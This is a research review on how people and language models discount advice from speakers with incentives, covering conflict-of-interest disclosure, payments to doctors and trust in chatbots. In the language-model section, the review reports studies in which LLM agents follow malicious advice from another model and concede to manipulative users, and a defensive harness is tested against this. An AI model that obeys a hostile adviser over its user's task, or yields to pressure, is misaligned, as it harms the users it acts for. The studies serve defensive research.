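| 0.2 | 1 | 98% | 92% | 52% |
| 0.5 | None | 88% | 12% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 98% | 50% | 66% |
| 0.8 | None | 96% | 4% | 96% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 98% | 8% | 92% |

When offered the bonus, all three advisers recommend a good card 98% of the time. They differ only in how often they would recommend a bad card, so the listener needs to estimate that rate. For the same reason, a denial is weak evidence of innocence.

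The bonus lowers her belief in the middle adviser's recommendation by 22 points, in the selfish one's by 17 and in the kind one's by 4. The drop is smaller for the selfish adviser than for the middle one because she trusted him less to begin with, since even without a bonus he doesn't much care which card she picks. If he didn't care about her at all, he would recommend good and bad cards equally often to get the bonus, and his advice would leave her belief at 50%.

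### Strangers, partners and referral bonuses

People might discount advice much more crudely than the model predicts, or hardly at all. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, a preprint by the same researchers, reports two experiments comparing people's judgments with the model's predictions. The first had 626 American participants. In one version, participants imagined that someone had researched credit cards, thought a particular card was the best and sent them a link to sign up. The adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and would receive a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. In the other versions, the advice was about a house, for which the adviser could earn a commission, or a medicine, for which a drug company could pay the adviser.

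Each participant rated the recommended option for all 16 combinations of adviser and incentive. They then rated how much each adviser, such as a stranger, cared about their well-being and how attractive each incentive, such as a $100 bonus, would be. The researchers used this second set of ratings as the model's values for benevolence and reward, so its predictions depended on participants' own judgments of the advisers and incentives.

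Participants believed the advice less as the adviser's incentive to mislead them grew, and more when they thought the adviser cared about them. The incentive also mattered less when the adviser was benevolent. Participants seem to have assumed that a partner wouldn't steer them towards a bad card for $10, though a stranger might.

Across the 16 combinations, the model's average predictions correlated with people's average ratings at .96 for the credit card, .94 for the house and .99 for the medicine, where 1 would be a perfect match. Averaging removes a lot of individual variation, and the correlation for single participants was .60 on average. Participants also rated every combination in turn, which makes the purpose of the experiment rather obvious. A participant who has just rated a $10 bonus and now sees $1,000 may change her rating because she can tell that the researchers expect the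 amount to matter.

Under a much simpler rule, people subtract the adviser's incentive from his benevolence and believe him according to what is left. The rule and the model each explained about 32% of the variation in individual answers, and the rule scored slightly better on a measure that penalises complexity. The model did better only in accounting for how much each increase in the bonus lowered belief in each adviser. Subtraction means that a $100 bonus lowers belief in a stranger and a partner by the same amount, which did not match people's answers.

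### When the listener shares the reward

When whatever benefits the adviser also benefits the listener, the model treats a bigger incentive as a reason for confidence, while the simple subtraction rule still treats it as a reason for doubt. The second experiment tested this with 555 new participants. In its scenarios, the credit card company now split the referral bonus equally between the adviser and the person who signed up. Estate agents earned the highest commissions on good houses sold at steep discounts by owners who needed to sell quickly. Drug companies paid doctors according to how well their earlier patients had done.

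This time, participants believed the advice more as the incentive grew. The model's predictions correlated with average ratings at .96 in all three versions. The subtraction rule's predictions correlated negatively with them, at −.59 for the credit card, −.21 for the house and −.49 for the medicine. A rule that added the incentive instead of subtracting it would have worked here, as Oktar and colleagues acknowledge, but it would have failed in the first experiment. People may well switch between two simple rules, but they would then need some way to tell which one to use.

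The result is less informative about trust than it first appears. Half of a $1,000 bonus is $500 for the listener, which makes the card a better choice for her even if she ignores everything the adviser says. A high commission likewise indicated a discounted house, and a large payment indicated a skilled doctor. The model represents such links with a number ρ (rho), which runs from −1, when the two people's rewards are opposed, to 1, when they always go together. If the adviser receives a high reward, the listener's starting belief that the option is good for her becomes:

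starting belief = (1 − ρ) × 50% + ρ × 100%, when ρ is zero or more

At ρ = 0.6, this is 80% instead of 50%, before she considers his advice. Participants may therefore have given higher ratings mainly because the incentive was evidence about the card.

The experimenters also made sure that participants understood the shared reward. They asked each participant whether she would benefit if the adviser received a large bonus, told her whether she was right, explained why the two rewards were linked, and asked again. They excluded 83 people who still didn't understand. The experiment therefore shows that people can use a shared interest once somebody has pointed it out, which is easier than noticing one themselves, for example when dealing with an estate agent.

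Negative values of ρ may explain an odd result from an earlier study of 77 people, which Oktar and colleagues published with the first version of the model. When a stranger recommended the card, ratings could fall below the midpoint of the scale, meaning participants thought the card was worse than others. Self-interest alone can't produce this in the simplified example, where the worst adviser is merely uninformative. But a participant might reasonably suspect that companies pay the largest bonuses to promote their worst cards. If ρ were −0.6, her starting belief would be 20%, and a recommendation from the example's middle adviser would raise it only to 33%.

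### When a gain becomes a motive to deceive

These experiments suggest refining the projected motive model. A speaker's gain is no reason for doubt if he gains only when the listener does. Suppose the company in the example pays the adviser his bonus only if the card turns out to be good for her. The selfish adviser (λ = 0.2) would still recommend a good card 98% of the time, but he would recommend a bad one 31% of the time instead of 92%. After he recommends the card, she should be 76% confident that it is good, compared with 69% if he earned no bonus at all, so this bonus makes a selfish adviser more credible.

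This fits easily with Levine's theory, because an adviser who shares the listener's interest has no need to lie. But under that theory, the listener or researcher must work out when the truth would keep a speaker from getting what he wants. Under the vigilance model, they would look at how the adviser's pay changes with the listener's choice. A car salesman who earns the same commission on every car has a reason to sell a customer something but no reason to prefer the blue car to the red one. She might discount his claim that this is a good time to buy and still believe him about which car is better.

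The experiments don't show whether people believe by default or stay alert all the time. Participants learned about the incentive and then had to give a rating, so nobody could observe what they would have thought unprompted. Average belief fell gradually as the bonus grew, but this is compatible with Levine's idea of a threshold that turns belief into suspicion, because each person could change abruptly, some at $10 and others at $1,000.

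Participants also rated only the card, so a low rating could mean, as in the persuasion experiments, that they thought the adviser was biased rather than lying. The model also assumes that the adviser knows how good the option is for the listener, even though a well-meaning romantic partner, for example, may know nothing about interest rates.

### Whether paid advisers do mislead

The credit card in these vignettes wasn't real, so they can't show whether people were right to discount the advice. *How Do Incentives Lead to Deception in Advisor–Client Interactions?* (Mackinger and Jonas, 2012) examined the advisers instead. Advisers who could earn an incentive by recommending a particular option recommended it more often than advisers with no such incentive, and passed on more information that favoured it. They also evaluated the information less favourably to the client. Some of the bias may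 therefore have come from how they thought about the options, and a client who looked only for deliberate lies would miss it.

*Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?* (Watson and Morgan, 2024) measured both how honestly people gave advice and how much others relied on what they learned from them. Two players answered the same questions, one after the other. The second player made a first attempt, then saw either the first player's advice or the first player's actual answer, which the paper called spying. Depending on the version, the payment rewarded cooperation, competition or neither. In the competitive version, advice was least honest and the second player relied least on information from the first, so the incentive was a useful clue to honesty in this game and people used it.

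People didn't make full use of the distinction between advice and spying, though. In the task described in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), players saw an image for two seconds and estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones it contained. On average, they moved 34% of the way towards the other player's answer when it came as advice and 37% when they had spied it. The small difference suggests that they relied mostly on their own estimates, however they learned the other player's answer. When players could choose between advice and spying, they preferred to spy, yet in that version advice influenced them more than spying did. Perhaps the players who chose advice already trusted their partner.

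### Motives that the listener has to infer

Vignettes state the exact size of the adviser's bonus, but outside the laboratory, listeners often have to infer an adviser's intentions from the advice itself, and people seem to be much worse at that. In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026) had participants play a game in which they guessed the size and position of a hidden rectangle from clues. One clue provider was helpful, one chose clues at random, and two tried to mislead without lying. A helpful provider might mark two opposite corners, while a misleading one might mark two points close together in the middle to make the rectangle seem much smaller than it is.

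Participants learned from the helpful provider about as well as an ideal reasoner could, even without being told that he was helpful. They usually noticed when a provider was unhelpful, but they had trouble recognising a misleading strategy and correcting for it. They assumed that the provider meant to help unless they received explicit feedback, and even then they did not adjust enough. Taking a turn as the provider did not fix this, and people who had done so had particular difficulty with clues that another provider had picked at random.

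Alister and colleagues call this a helpful bias, and it looks a lot like the truth-default applied to intentions. It also limits what we can conclude from the credit card experiments. People can reason sensibly about a motive that somebody has described to them, but a client who never wonders what her adviser earns won't take the adviser's incentive into account.

Misleading with true statements is common in paid advice because it is safer than lying. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an investigator funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not. A vigilant listener can consider what else he could have said. He would presumably have preferred to report that most patients improved, so his choice of "some" suggests that he couldn't truthfully say "most".

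In one set of simulations, listeners who assumed the speaker was trying to inform them learned quickly from cooperative speakers, but a speaker with an agenda could easily persuade them. Vigilant listeners came closer to the truth even when the speaker only wanted to persuade, though they needed more evidence. How much vigilance is worthwhile therefore depends on how often speakers have an agenda. The bias toward assuming that speakers are helpful, which Alister and colleagues found, may serve people well among friends but cost them money with an adviser paid on commission.

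### Language models as judges of advice

Language models now read product reviews and sales pitches for their users, so it matters whether they discount what a paid speaker says. Wu and colleagues gave ten language models the credit card, house and medicine vignettes, along with the questions about benevolence and incentives. They used each language model's own ratings of the advisers and incentives to calculate the vigilance model's predictions for it, as they had for the human participants.

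| Language models | Correlation with the vigilance model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3-70B | .79 to .91 | .92 to .94 |
| o1, o3-mini | About .7 | .71 to .86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | .33 | .64 |
| Three small open models | .29 to .61 | .27 to .70 |

The four models in the first row discounted advice much as people do. The models in the middle two rows did worse. These are reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 was fairly consistent with the vigilance model when the advice was addressed to it (.79), but the relationship disappeared when it was helping a user who had received the advice (−.14).

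The researchers then tested real paid recommendations, using transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos with the brand names removed. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B how good each product was, how much the channel gained from the deal and how far viewers could trust the channel. The correlations with the vigilance model were now between −.01 and .19. Adding a sentence that asked the language model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, and the increase was statistically significant in eight, but the highest correlation was still only .31. The fit was also generally better for the shortest transcripts than for the longest, which suggests that other details in the sales talk led the language models to give less weight to motive.

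Some of the drop probably comes from the design. All 300 speakers had a sponsor, whereas the vignettes varied the incentive from nothing to $1,000 and the adviser from a stranger to a partner. If the speakers' motives hardly differ, they can't explain much of the variation in ratings, even for a judge who discounts every advertisement by the right amount. The language models also received all 16 vignettes in one conversation, which made the differences obvious, but received each advertisement separately. And the transcripts contain claims about the product, such as its price or features, that a sensible judge would use but the vigilance model leaves out.

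Newer language models have since replaced all of these. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, as agents that act for a user. The agents had to find a safe download among malicious websites, pick the best deal from online listings that included a scam, or choose the code change that fixed a security flaw. Another language model, which knew the right answer, was told to give advice that would either help the agent or mislead it. The agent saw only a suggestion from an external adviser.

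Without advice, the agents solved about 71% of the tasks. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and malicious advice lowered it to roughly 31%. Yet the agents could tell bad advice from good. Asked to rate the suggested action from −1 (harmful to the task) to 1 (ideal), they gave malicious suggestions an average of −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the agents trusted the adviser naively and did not evaluate the advice unless asked. People similarly fail to use what they know about motives until something brings it to mind, although the cause may be quite different. Robinson and colleagues suspect that training rewards language models for going along with what users say.

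Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a warning in the agent's instructions that the suggestion might be manipulative. The other, which they call a vigilance harness, queries the language model separately about what action the adviser is recommending, how good that action is, and what the agent would do without advice. The second and third queries leave out the adviser's message, so his arguments can't influence the answers. The harness then updates an estimate of the adviser's benevolence, again called λ, and the agent follows him only if λ exceeds an estimate of its own ability. The table gives approximate success rates, calculated from the average changes that Robinson and colleagues report.

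| | Malicious advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

With the harness, the agents did nearly as well under malicious advice as they had with no adviser, but they also lost most of the benefit of good advice. This is partly because the harness's estimate of λ starts at 0.5, and a suggestion with the average rating for helpful advice (0.54) raises it only to about 0.57, so an agent with an estimated ability of 0.7 would still follow its own judgment. The harness protected the agents largely by making them ignore the adviser, which a person can also do without any insight into the adviser's motives.

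In *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026), simulated users disputed the answers of seven language models, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. This is pressure from a user, not paid advice, but the problem is similar, because a model that always gives way and one that never does are equally poor at telling a correction from a manipulation. The paper therefore measures discrimination, meaning how much more readily a model gave way to users who were right, separately from its overall readiness to give way. A model that conceded to 80% of right users and 20% of wrong ones would score about 1.7 for discrimination, and one that treated both alike would score 0.

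The two GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8 and gave way to a wrong user at most a quarter of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models scored below 0.9, and Llama 3.3-70B gave way to almost everyone. The same Llama model had closely matched people's answers to the vignettes, so judging a described motive well evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to a pushy user. When the user cited a textbook that the model could not look up, five of the seven models became more likely to concede, and four of them got worse at telling right users from wrong ones.

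An instruction to change an answer only for good reasons mostly made the language models change their answers less often. When users claimed expertise, Llama gave in to those who were wrong 11% of the time with the instruction, down from 97%, but it also gave in less to those who were right, 38% of the time instead of 99%. The models did much better in a second study, where they had a fact to rely on. They acted as customer-service agents who were allowed to change an account only if the system confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven, including Llama, never made a change without that confirmation, however hard the user pressed.

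## Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

People seldom think about what an adviser earns unless something prompts them, so regulators often require advisers to disclose it. For example, a doctor may have to tell her patient that a drug company pays her. Regulators hope the patient will then trust her advice less, by about the right amount. This might not happen if the doctor behaves differently once the patient has been warned, or if the patient doesn't know how much to discount the advice.

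### Coins in a jar

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) argues that disclosure can leave people worse off. The evidence came from 147 students who played a game about the value of six jars of coins, which Cain describes in a dissertation of the same title. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers could examine each jar closely, knew it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

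Estimators earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. Some advisers earned money on the same terms. The others earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value. Half of their estimators learned this from a note in large bold type under the advice. Advisers also recorded a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate, so the researchers could compare each adviser's advice with what the adviser believed.

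| Average | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between advice and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
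| Adviser's earnings per jar | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when the estimator knew about the conflict. Estimators seem to have discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the increase. The advice rose by $4.00, while the gap between the advice and their guesses grew by less than $2.50. Their guesses became less accurate and they earned about a fifth less, although the drop in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

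The jars were an awkward test because most people underestimated their value, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. When advisers disclosed their conflict, the average guess was almost exactly the jars' average value of $18.16. Estimators still lost money because their individual guesses were further off than without disclosure.

A second experiment avoided this problem by asking 261 people about the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,000, and those who had to disclose it in their own handwriting suggested $255,000. Estimators went about $11,000 below the first figure and $26,000 below the second, removing roughly a quarter of the exaggeration when they didn't know about the conflict and two-fifths when they did. By that measure, disclosure made them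 better judges of the advice. But it raised the advice by about $19,000 and the estimators' discount by only about $15,000. Estimators' earnings fell from $1.37 to $0.87 per house, a statistically significant drop.

### Why warnings can backfire

An adviser who expects a client to discount his advice may inflate it to compensate, which Cain calls strategic exaggeration. He may also feel freer to mislead her because she has been warned, an effect called moral licensing. The University of St Andrews' *Conflicts of Interest* (2025) lists both among the unintended consequences of declaring an interest.

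Neither reaction is inevitable. In the experiment reported in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, advisers did not expect disclosure to change much about how people responded to their advice, and they did not think it made deception more acceptable. Deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure. However, when Sunita Sah, who studies conflicts of interest, repeated the house-price experiment, disclosure again led advisers to give more biased advice. Her data alone showed that disclosure had little effect on the people receiving the advice, but when she combined her results with the original ones, disclosure left them financially worse off.

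Listeners may discount too little because a number is hard to ignore once they have heard it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Others read a vaguer warning or were told that the number was random. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the type of warning made no significant difference.

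Disclosure has worked better in some other experiments, which Cain and Banker (2020) review in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* Koch and Schmidt found that it reduced bias when listeners received feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sah found it when advisers worked under a medical norm of putting patients first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made it unrealistically clear that an adviser was lying. A doctor who prescribes too many opioids may sincerely believe that her patients need them, and a patient would struggle to prove otherwise.

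Cain has an obvious interest in defending his result, but the objection is reasonable. It suggests that disclosure deters lies that somebody could expose but does less to reduce sincere bias. Reputation may not be enough either. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy describe a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect, and they still conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse. They add that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

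### Complying with advice that people trust less

A client who correctly discounts the advice may still follow it because refusing is awkward. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain asked members of the public to choose between two die-roll lotteries. Lottery A had much better prizes, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. A stranger acting as adviser recommended one lottery, but would win a prize only if the chooser took lottery B.

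Most advisers recommended B. When they did not disclose their interest, 53% of the recipients of this bad advice followed it. When they did, 81% followed it, although they were less inclined to think that the adviser had put the recipient's interests first. Recipients could see both lists of prizes, so they can't have taken the disclosure as a hint that B was better than it looked. They said they felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about turning the adviser down. Disclosure also raised compliance when the prizes were larger, from 36% to 82%.

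Later experiments changed how people learned of the conflict or made their choice. The table shows how many followed a recommendation to take B.

| Change | Adviser disclosed in person, choice made in front of him | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| A third party disclosed, and the adviser knew | 92% | 72% |
| A third party disclosed, and the adviser didn't know | 92% | 47% |
| The chooser could revise the choice after the adviser left | 88% | 50% |
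| The chooser decided in private from the start | 88% | 59% |

All of these changes reduced the pressure, but privacy did not eliminate it. Among people who decided in private, 59% followed the bad advice after a disclosure, compared with 15% without one.

Rejecting advice after a disclosure may also look like an accusation. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *Insinuation Anxiety*, found that people worried it would suggest they thought the adviser was biased. The worry arose whether the disclosure was voluntary or required by law, and whether the conflict was large or small, but it was weaker when an outside source disclosed the conflict. In one of their experiments, a man on a ferry offered passengers a choice of rewards for completing a survey: $5 or a mystery lottery worth less on average. When he made no recommendation, 8% chose the lottery, compared with 20% when he recommended it and 42%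 when he also said he would get a bonus if they took it.

These passengers trusted the man less once they knew about his bonus, but a researcher who recorded only what they chose might conclude the opposite. Studies of motive therefore need to ask people what they believe as well as watch what they do.

Disclosure sometimes increases trust. In a randomised experiment with about 450 men, some saw a video in which a surgeon admitted being biased towards surgery for prostate cancer. They were more likely to choose surgery than men who did not hear the admission (74% against 65%), apparently because the admission made the surgeon seem more expert.

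### Payments to doctors

In 2014 the US government began publishing the payments that drug and device companies make to doctors, in a database called Open Payments. Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, surveyed 1,388 adults who had kept the same main doctor, once around the time of the first release and again two years later. The comparison group was residents of three states that had already published such payments.

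Trust in people's own doctors fell by 0.56 points relative to the comparison group, on a scale from 5 to 25, and trust in the medical profession fell by 0.35. These are declines of 2% to 3%. Although people initially trusted their own doctor much more than doctors in general (20.5 against 15.4), there is no sign that they blamed the profession and excused the doctor they knew. The two estimates are too uncertain to show which kind of trust fell more.

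Only about 3% of respondents knew whether their own doctor had received payments, so most of the lost trust can't have come from patients looking up their own doctors, and patients whose doctors took no money probably became more suspicious too. Kanter and colleagues suspect the cause was news coverage, which concentrated on doctors who received very large sums, although the median payment in 2015 was $201 for the year. However, only 144 respondents lived in the comparison states, and something else might have changed there between the two surveys.

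Patients may react differently when the adviser disclosing a conflict is their own doctor. In *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, Rose, Sah and colleagues report a randomised experiment with 1,903 patients whose doctors had each earned more than $20,000 from industry in a year. Patients who received a disclosure by post knew more about their doctor's payments afterwards, but their trust in the doctor and the hospital did not change significantly.

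Surveys elsewhere also suggest that people can be suspicious of doctors in general without distrusting their own. *Healthcare consumers' perceptions of incentive-linked prescribing*, a review of earlier research, found that in some studies patients thought payments could influence prescribing, but fewer said they trusted their own doctor less. Some saw contact with drug companies as a way for doctors to learn. *Pharmaceutical marketing and patient trust* (Makowska, Ozaki and Ozieranski, 2026) reports a survey of 1,057 people in Poland, 83.4% of whom had noticed signs of drug marketing aimed at doctors. On average, respondents rated their trust in doctors at 6.3 out of 10 and their trust in drug companies at 5.0.

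Patients who doubt all doctors equally will misjudge some of them, because payments vary widely between specialties. Doherty, Lines and colleagues (2026), in *The Elephant in the Operating Room*, counted payments to Australian specialists over nine years. They found that 17.8% of specialists had received at least one payment, but only 1.3% of emergency doctors had, compared with 52.8% of dermatologists.

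### How much to discount

People who know that a doctor or researcher has a conflict of interest still don't know how much it has distorted what she says. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2024), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, asked economists and a representative sample of Americans how much they would trust research findings if the authors had various interests in the result. On average, a conflict reduced trust in an economics paper by 30%. The amount of money made little difference, with a $10,000 consulting fee reducing trust by 37% and a $1 million fee by 44%. When a company supplied the data and kept the right to review the results, trust fell by 52%.

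Barrios and colleagues argue that the 30% figure understates the problem, because readers already expect some papers to have conflicts. By their count, 59% of recent papers in a leading economics journal did. Suppose an unconflicted paper is worth 1 and a conflicted one is worth v. Before hearing anything about the authors, a reader should value a paper at the average of the two, and learning of a conflict reduces that by 30%:

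v = 0.7 × (0.41 × 1 + 0.59 × v)

This gives v ≈ 0.49, so a paper with a conflict of interest is worth about half as much as one without. The calculation is simplified, but it agrees with the researchers' estimate of less than half.

Conflicts of interest seem to distort some kinds of research much more than others. Barrios and colleagues pooled reviews of medical research and found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.4 times as likely as others to report significant results favouring the sponsor. Industry sponsorship multiplied the odds of a significant result by 1.3 in randomised trials and by 22.4 in observational studies. Some of this difference may not be bias, since companies presumably prefer to test drugs they expect to work. Even so, readers can better judge how far to doubt a study if they know its design as well as who paid for it.

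A client deciding how much to discount an adviser's recommendation has a similar problem. To apply the formal model of vigilance, she has to estimate the adviser's benevolence as well as his bonus, and a disclosure usually reveals only the bonus, if that. Her discount can also become outdated as soon as he learns of it, because he can adjust his advice to offset it.

Suppose a buyer is considering a car worth £10,000, and every adviser she might consult discloses the same commission, which rises with the price she pays. Half of them honestly say the car is worth £10,000, while the other half, swayed by the commission, say £12,000. She can't tell which kind of adviser she has, so she might sensibly subtract £1,000 from whatever she hears. Her estimate is then £1,000 too low with an honest adviser and £1,000 too high with a biased one. But if the biased advisers expect the discount and say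 £13,000, she ends up at £12,000, as they wanted. Her estimate is then £2,000 too high with a biased adviser, the same as if she hadn't discounted the advice, and still £1,000 too low with an honest one.

Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, found that disclosure can make people distrust honest advisers too much. Advisers gained trust when they recommended something against their own interest, but an honest adviser can do that only when the better option pays him less.

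Companies can adapt to disclosure as well. *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* found that after the American law took effect, surgeons received more payments, mostly food and drink, but the median payment was smaller. Smaller gifts do not necessarily buy less influence.

An unbiased second opinion may help more than a warning about the conflict of interest. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it alongside unbiased advice. If an independent mechanic values the car at £10,000, the buyer can see that the adviser's valuation of £13,000 is £3,000 too high. She could not have worked that out from his commission.

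## What people take a chatbot's motive to be

When a woman asks a chatbot which car to buy, the chatbot earns no commission and has no use for money. The projected motive model predicts that she is unlikely to think of doubting it, because she sees no reason for it to deceive her. The company that runs the chatbot may still profit from her choice, but she may not think of the company as the speaker.

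### Offers from a machine

In *Bad News?*, Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022) report that customers responded better to an AI agent than to a human when an offer was worse than expected, and better to a human when it was better than expected. Their example is an Uber customer who rides downtown and then finds that the trip back costs three times as much. She is more likely to accept the price, and to use Uber again, if an AI agent sets it. The researchers explain both results by perceived intentions, because customers see a machine as neither selfish nor kind and so don't resent it for a bad offer or reward it for a good one.

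The first result fits the projected motive model only loosely, because a price cannot be true or false and a customer can resent one without suspecting a lie. Uber also still has a selfish interest, since it collects the triple fare whoever announces it. Garvey and colleagues call this a "blind spot" and ask whether companies should use AI to get round people's resistance to poor offers.

Customers responded more warmly to a good offer when the machine making it had a humanlike body and face. According to the American Marketing Association's *Strategies for leveraging AI in the customer experience*, a humanlike design makes people see benevolence behind good news but can make them suspicious when the news is bad. The design doesn't change who gains from the offer, so people seem to infer a motive partly from the machine's appearance.

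The claim that people see no kindness in machines seems less well supported. In an experiment reported in *Too good to be true* (2024), a person or a robot offered participants a cookie, sometimes with $2. When offered only the cookie, participants thought the two had equally good intentions. When the offer included money, they thought the robot had better intentions than the human and suspected it of fewer hidden reasons. Both differences were over three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is fairly large. Both agents explained that they had leftovers from a meal with friends. Participants found this more convincing from the robot, which suggests they didn't examine its story very closely.

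The two sets of results may be compatible. People tend to imagine a hidden catch when they can't explain a generous offer, such as a stranger handing out money. Lebrun (2025) gives the example of a cheap airline ticket, which people find less suspicious if the advertisement admits the seats are uncomfortable. An unexpectedly low price from a company's employee may need less explaining than a stranger's $2, so people give the human credit for it.

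### Belief without a trigger

Having no motive to deceive isn't enough to make a speaker worth believing. In Oktar and colleagues' model, advice is uninformative if the adviser gets no bonus and doesn't care about the listener. If people saw neither selfishness nor kindness in a chatbot, they would need some other reason to follow its advice. They may think of it as an instrument, like a thermometer, which has no motives but still gives the right temperature.

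Truth-default theory holds that people believe what they are told, without needing a reason to, unless something triggers doubt. In *Automated Trust*, Levine (2026) argues that this leaves people vulnerable to misinformation from AI when no trigger is present. He begins with students who used references that an AI had made up. Two of his five triggers for doubt would rarely help such a student, because the chatbot has no visible motive to deceive and sounds just as fluent when it is wrong. The student would have to spot a contradiction, already know the literature, or hear a warning from someone else. Levine considers fact-checking the best way to find out what is true, but people who have no doubts are unlikely to start checking.

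Looking for a motive can help a listener catch lies, but it would not have protected the student, because an invented reference may be an error that benefits nobody.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how people treat answers of this kind. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always decline to answer. Some could consult a language model that the researchers chose because it almost always got these questions wrong. In some versions, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. The table shows the share of questions they declined to answer.

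| Experiment | No money: without AI | No money: with AI | Money: without AI | Money: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI answers | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Stored wrong answers | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Participants also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Reminder of the payment at each question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| AI answer appeared automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, participants without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and those with it got 9.2%. So some people must have given up answers they would have got right by themselves. Yet average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

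Money made people somewhat more careful. In the experiment with reminders, they asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. But they still answered far too often. With these payments, answering is worthwhile only for someone with a better than even chance of being right. Participants with AI were right 16% of the time and wrong about 76% of the time, so they lost 6 cents per question, while those without it lost about half a cent.

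### Competence or a missing motive

These results don't show that people relied on the AI because it had no motive to deceive them, since they may simply have thought it knew the answers. Neither a person nor a machine has much to gain by lying about the colour of a cartoon turtle, so motive could hardly have affected the result. Marcoccia and colleagues list several possible causes that they can't yet separate: people may trust the AI, having an answer available may make it feel easier to commit to one, or fluent wording may suppress the sense of not knowing.

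Some indirect evidence suggests that a missing motive isn't the whole explanation. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people usually move only about a third of the way towards another person's answer, even when moving further would make them more accurate. Many of those advisers presumably had no reason to mislead anyone either. The comparison is rough, though, because people can move partway towards another person's number but have to choose between a green turtle and a brown one.

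People can also judge a chatbot's intentions separately from its competence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants saw an interface that exposed a chatbot's manipulative tactics. These participants rated its good intentions at 3.51 on average, compared with 5.02 among those who didn't see the interface, which was the largest effect on any measure of trust. They did not necessarily think the chatbot was less competent.

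A researcher could separate the two explanations by giving everyone the same wrong answers and varying whether the answers appear to come from a chatbot or a person, how often that source has been right before, and whether anyone profits when the participant accepts an answer. If people rely on a source because they see no motive to deceive, they should trust a chatbot and an unpaid person with the same record about equally, and trust both less when somebody profits. If they rely on it because it seems competent, the record should matter much more than the profit. If they still trust the chatbot more than an unpaid person with the same record, the cause may be fluency. The researcher would also have to measure reliance without asking about honesty, since the question could raise doubts. The profit would have to go to a company, because a chatbot can't spend money.

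### Advertising in the major assistants

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its free and cheapest paid tiers. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company promises to label ads, keep them visually separate from answers and not let them influence the answers. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. More than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week.

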